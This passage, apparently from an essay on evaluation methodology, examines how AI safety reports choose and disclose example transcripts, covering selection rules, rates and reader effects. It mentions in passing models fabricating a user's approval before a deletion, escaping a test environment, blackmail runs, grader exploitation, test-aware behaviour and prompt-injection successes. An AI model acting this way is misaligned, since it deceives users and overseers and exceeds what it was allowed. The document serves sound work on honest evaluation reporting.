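The best evidence on the other side comes from *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well one model can convey a criterion to another, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The first model uses a written definition to label texts as meeting the criterion or not. The second, which in these tests was a copy of the first, is given 30 of the labeled texts and writes its best guess at the rule that produced the labels. The first model then applies that rule to new texts. The score is how much information the new labels share with the original ones, in bits, with a maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no label.

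The researchers then added example texts to the definition and tried about ten ways of choosing or writing them. For example, they searched for the texts that most improved the score and for pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. They concluded that "no way of choosing or writing examples beats arbitrary examples" with the same kind of label.

The most precise test covered 449 criteria. The receiving model forwarded four of the 30 labeled texts instead of writing a rule. Texts it chose did no better than texts drawn at random. The difference was 0.000 bits for both models tested, with 95% intervals extending no more than 0.002 bits in either direction.

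Other comparisons were much less precise. In one, Llama-70B searched for the six most useful examples for each of 48 criteria. These beat arbitrary examples by 0.014 bits on one group of criteria and 0.026 on the other, but both intervals included zero and reached about 0.05. Examples also helped so little that choosing them well could make little difference. With the definition alone, the score was 0.036 bits for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.043 for Llama-70B, and four random examples added 0.006 on average.

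One search suggests that the particular examples can still matter. For a criterion about absurd humor, the score was 0.190 bits with the definition alone, and 0.211, 0.242 and 0.329 with three different random sets of four examples. The set chosen by the search scored 0.288, less than the best random set. So even when a selection rule does no better than chance on average, an analyst's result can depend on which examples it happens to pick.

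Most of these comparisons held the label fixed, which is a bigger limitation for anyone choosing transcripts. Swapping the "satisfies" and "does not satisfy" headings above examples that the models had written lowered the score by about 0.013 bits for each of these two models, twice as much as random examples had raised it. Choosing between runs of one scenario often means choosing between a refusal and a harmful act, which is a change of label. The null result is more relevant to an author who has already decided to show a severe run and is choosing among three. Even then, the examples were separate texts meant to teach a criterion, and the study doesn't address whether three severe runs would support the same account of why the model misbehaved.

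### Repeating the analysis under several rules

An evaluator can test whether the choice of transcripts changes a study's findings by repeating the same analysis on the same pool with different selection rules. Including several random draws with different seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. If another rule's result falls outside that range, the rule has made a detectable difference.

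Suppose a study has 50 scenarios, each with the same scores as the example pool of 20 runs, and the later analysis measures average severity.

| Selection rule | Average severity of the 50 selected runs |
|---|---|
| Random draw, repeated | 2.45 on average, with 95% of draws between about 1.8 and 3.1 |
| Median score | 1 |
| Nearest to the mean | 2 |
| Highest score | 9 |

The median and highest-score rules clearly change the result. The nearest-to-mean rule is biased too, but 50 scenarios aren't enough to show it. With 400, the range for random draws would narrow to about 2.2 to 2.7, and a result of 2 would fall outside it. An analysis of something unrelated to severity, such as which tool the agent used first, might produce the same result under all four rules.

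Skapars and Manino come close to this design when they sweep the weight w and recalculate the results for every value. Measuring the outcome with a judge that played no part in the selection also guards against mistaking the optimizer's curse for a real difference between rules. The evaluator should name the main rule in advance and report the other rules' results beside its own.

Resampling every sentence 100 times takes too much compute to repeat for many selection rules. A researcher could instead compare two rules on a few scenarios, for example by starting one analysis from random runs and the other from runs that ended in blackmail. If the two analyses find different causes, each result applies only to the kind of run its analysis started from.

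## What published reports disclose, and what readers take from examples

An evaluator can repeat an analysis under several selection rules, but readers of a published report usually can't because they don't have the other transcripts, so they depend on what the developer discloses. The most useful facts are the size of the pool, the selection rule, how often the behavior occurred, any cuts or changes to the text, and where to find the full transcript.

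Developers disclose very different amounts, even within one document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and contains examples from several pools. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) presents seven cases that OpenAI's models found in ChatGPT conversations.

| Example | Pool | Selection rule | Rate | Edits |
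|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: training transcript that mentions a grader | Flagged transcripts, number not given | Random | Charted for four groups of transcripts | Truncated |
| Anthropic: misbehavior during internal use | Monitored outputs, number not given | Not given | Upper limits only | Short quotations with cuts |
| Anthropic: escape from a partner's test environment | "Thousands of trials" | Reported "for transparency" | One case in those trials | Summary, no transcript |
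| Sheahan: seven ChatGPT conversations | "Millions of conversations" | "Representative" | Not given | Translated, redacted and rephrased |

None of the four links to a full transcript. Privacy is a good reason to withhold ChatGPT users' conversations, but without full transcripts the other columns are more important.

### "Randomly sampled", from what?

The first example comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Anthropic wanted to know how often the model's reasoning mentioned a grader when the prompt hadn't, so it had Claude Opus 4.8 label each transcript yes or no. It then printed a "randomly sampled example from the subset of transcripts that were graded positively".

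This is a good description of a draw. It identifies the population, and according to the caption, the transcript refers to a grader twice and the truncated version includes both references. A reader can therefore see all the text that mentions a grader, but not whether the model later acted on the idea. Anthropic thinks that in most flagged cases the model doesn't exploit the grader.

Matching the example to a rate is harder. Anthropic mainly discusses agentic coding, where a majority of the long transcripts mentioned a grader at the start of this training. The transcript drawn as the example is from a math task. Anthropic says so, and its chart gives separate rates for long and short transcripts outside agentic coding, but it doesn't say which group this transcript belongs to. A reader who skipped the caption could easily assume that the majority figure for agentic coding applies to math.

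### "Rare", per what?

Anthropic also runs an automated monitor over internal use of its models. For Fable 5.1, the company lists eight examples under four headings. In one, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model quoted the user as writing something they never wrote. In the headings, Anthropic describes the behavior as "rare", with a limit of 0.01% of monitored completions, or "very rare", with a limit of 0.001%.

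Attaching numbers to those words is more informative than saying "rare" alone. But Anthropic doesn't give the total number of completions, so readers can't convert the limits into numbers of cases. With 10 million completions, "rare" could mean up to 1,000 cases.

The unit matters too. If a completion is a single response and an agent session has 200 of them, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect about 2% of sessions:

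1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

That share is the highest the limit allows if cases occur independently, and it would be lower if they cluster in a few sessions. The monitored traffic also mixes employees' ordinary work with test transcripts, and the monitor counts only the cases it detects. The limits are still reassuring about how often employees are likely to see this behavior, but they are less informative about how often a long task will include it.

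### "Representative", of what?

Sheahan had models look for conversations where the user's mood worsened, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain it. The examples include a wrong answer about an earthquake, a spreadsheet program that deleted a user's data, and a conversation where ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer of help.

Sheahan calls these "representative examples", and the caption describes them as "illustrating a range of misaligned model behaviors". The two phrases fit different selection rules. A representative set could be a random draw or the most typical case from each cluster the judges found, while a set that illustrates a range is a coverage set. The seven cases look more like a coverage set because each involves a different problem, but no rates or cluster sizes appear beside them.

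They also differ in severity. According to Sheahan, four clearly fail to comply with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), one is a minor violation, one is borderline, and one is probably not a violation. The judges score severity from 0 to 7, so adding one column would have shown each score.

Even a random draw from this pool would represent only conversations that showed signs of displeasure. A wrong answer that flatters the user is less likely to be in it. Sheahan reports that the judges did find some problems users seemed not to notice, but the search still started from a change in mood. Conversations in which mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation. That ratio alone doesn't show how common violations were, since it would be the same if the rates were 2% and 1% or 60% and 30%.

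Sheahan's team translated examples into English, removed direct quotations and rephrased model outputs to match. Readers therefore get a description of each case, which is enough to understand the problem but not to judge whether the label was right.

The more modest word "example" avoids some of this trouble because it implies nothing about how common a behavior is. Anthropic printed three excerpts in its card for Claude Mythos Preview under a heading that begins "Example shortcomings", from which readers can also tell that someone looked for shortcomings.

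### Incidents left out of the report

Authors also choose which incidents to mention. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, along with access to many internal chat channels, and asked it whether the draft was fair. Anthropic printed the review, which described the draft as accurate and candid but added, "My reservations concern selection rather than accuracy".

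According to the review, staff had grouped the escape from the partner's test environment with two other worrying observations, which the draft reported only in aggregate. The draft also left out a borderline test result and some known gaps in the tests. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' permission to describe the two observations, that neither was as concerning as the published case, and that the borderline result was within statistical noise.

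Those are reasonable explanations, and readers know about the omissions only because Anthropic published the review. The review is weaker as an independent check, because the reviewer was one of Anthropic's own models and the prompt told it that Anthropic didn't want to disclose competitively sensitive information. The review is also a single run. Anthropic describes prompting one instance, and another might have listed different omissions.

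Covering every case found avoids the problem of choosing among them. In its assessment of the UK AI Security Institute incident, Anthropic examined one "primary transcript" in depth and then discussed the other eight in which Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of the test. The label "primary" doesn't explain how that transcript was chosen, but the choice matters less when readers also learn about the other eight and know that there were 43 runs.

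Anthropic wrote in its report on the earlier break-ins that its search found no others "of similar or worse severity", which leaves open how many milder ones it found. Staff found the set of transcripts that the first search had missed while gathering material to share with METR, so giving outsiders access can help a developer learn more about its own pool of transcripts.

A developer may also edit an outside evaluator's report. In a note on independence that opens its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) discloses that it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version, but readers do not learn what Anthropic changed.

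### A rate can describe the wrong thing

Printing a rate beside an example helps only if the two refer to the same thing. Anthropic reports two success rates for its tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The security company Gray Swan gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning switched on, 0.3% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios, or 17.5%. An author could put either figure beside a transcript of a successful attack, although only the first is a rate per attempt.

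The model named in the heading may not have written the transcript, either. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead. In this test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts overall but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so any successful attack printed from this test would show Opus 4.8 failing. Labeling the transcript "Fable 5.1" would describe what a customer might encounter but would mislead anyone studying Fable 5.1.

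Reported settings can also be wrong. Gray Swan found that runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used the models' reasoning mode, because a default had changed.

A reported rate also needs a definition of what it counts. Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls the prevalence "surprisingly unclear" and blames confusing wording and incomplete results. One difficulty is that a transcript scores 5 or less if the model recognizes the test but does nothing about it, so the model could be recognizing the test in well over 43% of transcripts. The other complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes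 behavior. So a reader of a printed audit transcript in which the model behaves well can't tell whether it would have acted the same way outside a test.

Comparisons between models sometimes omit the rate. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with that many tasks, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of flags. If the counts were 20 and 10, two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 10% of the time. Chance could not plausibly explain a difference between 2,000 and 1,000 flags.

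### The dispute over the Claude Opus 4 card

In a public argument over the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a critic and an author interpreted the same examples differently. The critic doubted that the tests would have stopped the release of a misaligned model. Developers run the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training, use the results to guide further training, and release a snapshot once enough tests pass. On this view, good behavior in the final tests partly reflects selection, even if the developer chooses the printed transcripts perfectly.

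A contributor to the alignment assessment replied that most of it hadn't worked that way. The team had mainly searched for inputs that made the model behave badly, both with automated tools and by hand. They found that the model tended to take drastic action like this on its own initiative, and noted that this was fairly easy to provoke, but they never built dedicated tests for it. The contributor conceded that the criticism still applies to such searches, since a developer could keep training until its best ones found nothing.

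The reply explains why some of the card's most discussed examples had no useful rate. They came from an adaptive search and showed only that a behavior could occur. The share of harmful runs in such a search mostly reflects how hard the searchers tried. The contributor also said that the assessment was meant to let people see what the team had seen and decide for themselves whether to be nervous. It was never meant as a *safety case*, an argument that a model is safe to release.

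Alarming examples can't show that a model is safe, and the contributor didn't claim they could. But the examples appeared in a document that accompanied a release, so it was natural for readers to ask how they supported the decision to release the model. A sentence beside each example stating its purpose would have answered part of the criticism.

The exchange also shows why publishing prompts is useful. The critic read the paper behind one test of manipulation and found that its prompts made it almost explicit that the model was being evaluated, which a count of runs would not have revealed.

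### What people remember from news stories

Communication researchers have studied a similar problem in journalism, where stories often give a statistic and then a few individual cases, called exemplars. Brosius and Bathelt (1994), in *The Utility of Exemplars in Persuasive Communications*, played people radio reports on local topics such as the food in a university cafeteria. The reports described what most people thought and included statements from individuals, with the mix of opinions in those statements varied between versions. Listeners' estimates of public opinion closely followed the individual statements and were hardly affected by the description of the majority. The effect on listeners' own opinions was weaker.

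Gibson and Zillmann's (1994) *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* is more relevant to the question of extreme transcripts. Participants read versions of a magazine story about carjacking that differed in how badly the example victims were hurt. Those who read about victims who died considered carjacking a more serious national problem than those who read about milder cases, although very few carjackings are fatal.

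A simple model shows what this could mean for the example pool of 20 runs, in which 15% were severe. Suppose readers estimate the rate by averaging the printed figure with the share of severe runs among the transcripts they see, giving some weight w to the transcripts:

estimate = w · (share of printed transcripts that are severe) + (1 − w) · 15%

| Weight on the transcripts | One severe transcript | One harmless transcript | One each of absent, mild and severe |
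|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 32% | 12% | 19% |
| 50% | 58% | 8% | 24% |

If readers give the example a weight of 20%, a severe transcript raises their estimate by 17 percentage points and a harmless one lowers it by 3. So when the behavior is uncommon, an extreme transcript distorts readers' sense of its frequency more than a typical one does. The coverage set distorts it far less than the severe transcript alone. The weights readers actually use are unknown and probably depend on how prominently the author prints the rate.

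Later reviews suggest that statistics aren't always so weak. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Zebregs et al., 2015), a meta-analysis, found that statistics had more influence than stories on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling et al., 2020) found that anecdotes tend to have more influence when people are emotionally engaged, as with a severe threat, and statistics when they aren't. Most of this work compares one kind of evidence with the other, whereas a good system card gives readers both. Still, a transcript of a model blackmailing someone resembles a severe threat, so readers may give it more weight than the statistics.

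None of these studies used AI transcripts. Reif and colleagues tested people on sets of model outputs, but they compared ways of displaying a whole set, not an example with a rate. Researchers could easily test the effect of an example by giving every reader the same rate, varying the transcript printed beside it, and asking how many of the next 100 runs would be severe. If readers' answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power would take about 100 readers per version, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 390.

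### What reporting formats ask about examples

Standard forms could prompt authors to disclose their selection rule, but most attention has gone to scores. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for every model release, with five parts: the types of input and output tested, the languages tested, capability results, safety results and a free-text space for footnotes. For each result, the developer names the ability or risk, the benchmark, the metric and the way of prompting. The developer does not have to report anything about example outputs.

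The sample card for the open model OLMo 2 gives a single safety score of 80.6 and notes in a footnote that the test combines six datasets. A reader learns how the model scored but not what its failures look like. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has a similarly brief purpose, which it states as providing "essential information" that includes known limitations and safety performance. A summary can do this without transcripts, in which case there is no selection to disclose.

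The Human Evaluation Datasheet includes a question about how researchers selected outputs, and rollout cards record what an analysis left out, so either would suit a report that prints examples better than an EvalCard would. But Dhar and colleagues are right that developers skip documentation that takes too long to write, and that readers overlook details buried in appendices. They also warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer meets a requirement by disclosing something incomplete or selectively positive. A form that asked only "Are the examples representative?" would invite this, because that question is easier to answer vaguely than a request for the number of runs and the selection rule.

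They ask developers to report every benchmark using one common prompting method where possible, and allow other results alongside. Developers could likewise agree to print one randomly drawn transcript for each behavior, next to any extreme or especially instructive ones. Readers could then compare the random transcripts across models.

### A disclosure note for the 20 runs

Suppose the author of the example report wants to show what severe behavior looks like but avoid the most extreme case. The author decides to print the run with the median score among those that scored 7 or more. Their scores are 7, 7 and 9, so two runs tie. A note beneath the transcript could read:

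> We ran this scenario 20 times with the same prompt and settings, and the tested model wrote every response. No run crashed, and we excluded none. A judge model scored each run's severity out of 10. Three runs scored 7 or more (15%; 95% interval 5% to 36%), and twelve scored 1. Before reading any transcripts, we decided to show the run with the median score among the severe ones. Two runs shared that score, 7, so we drew one at random, using seed 11 and a list in launch order. We cut two long tool results, marked in the text, and changed nothing else.

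The note takes about 100 words. If space is short, the author could move most of it to an appendix and leave one line under the transcript: "One of 3 severe runs out of 20, drawn at random from the two tied at the median severe score." That line keeps the rate next to the example, where it is most likely to offset the example's influence on readers.

If any runs had crashed, the exclusions line would need to give their number. An author who read the transcripts before choosing the rule should say that instead. The rate would be the same, but readers would know that the author could have chosen the rule to suit the transcript.
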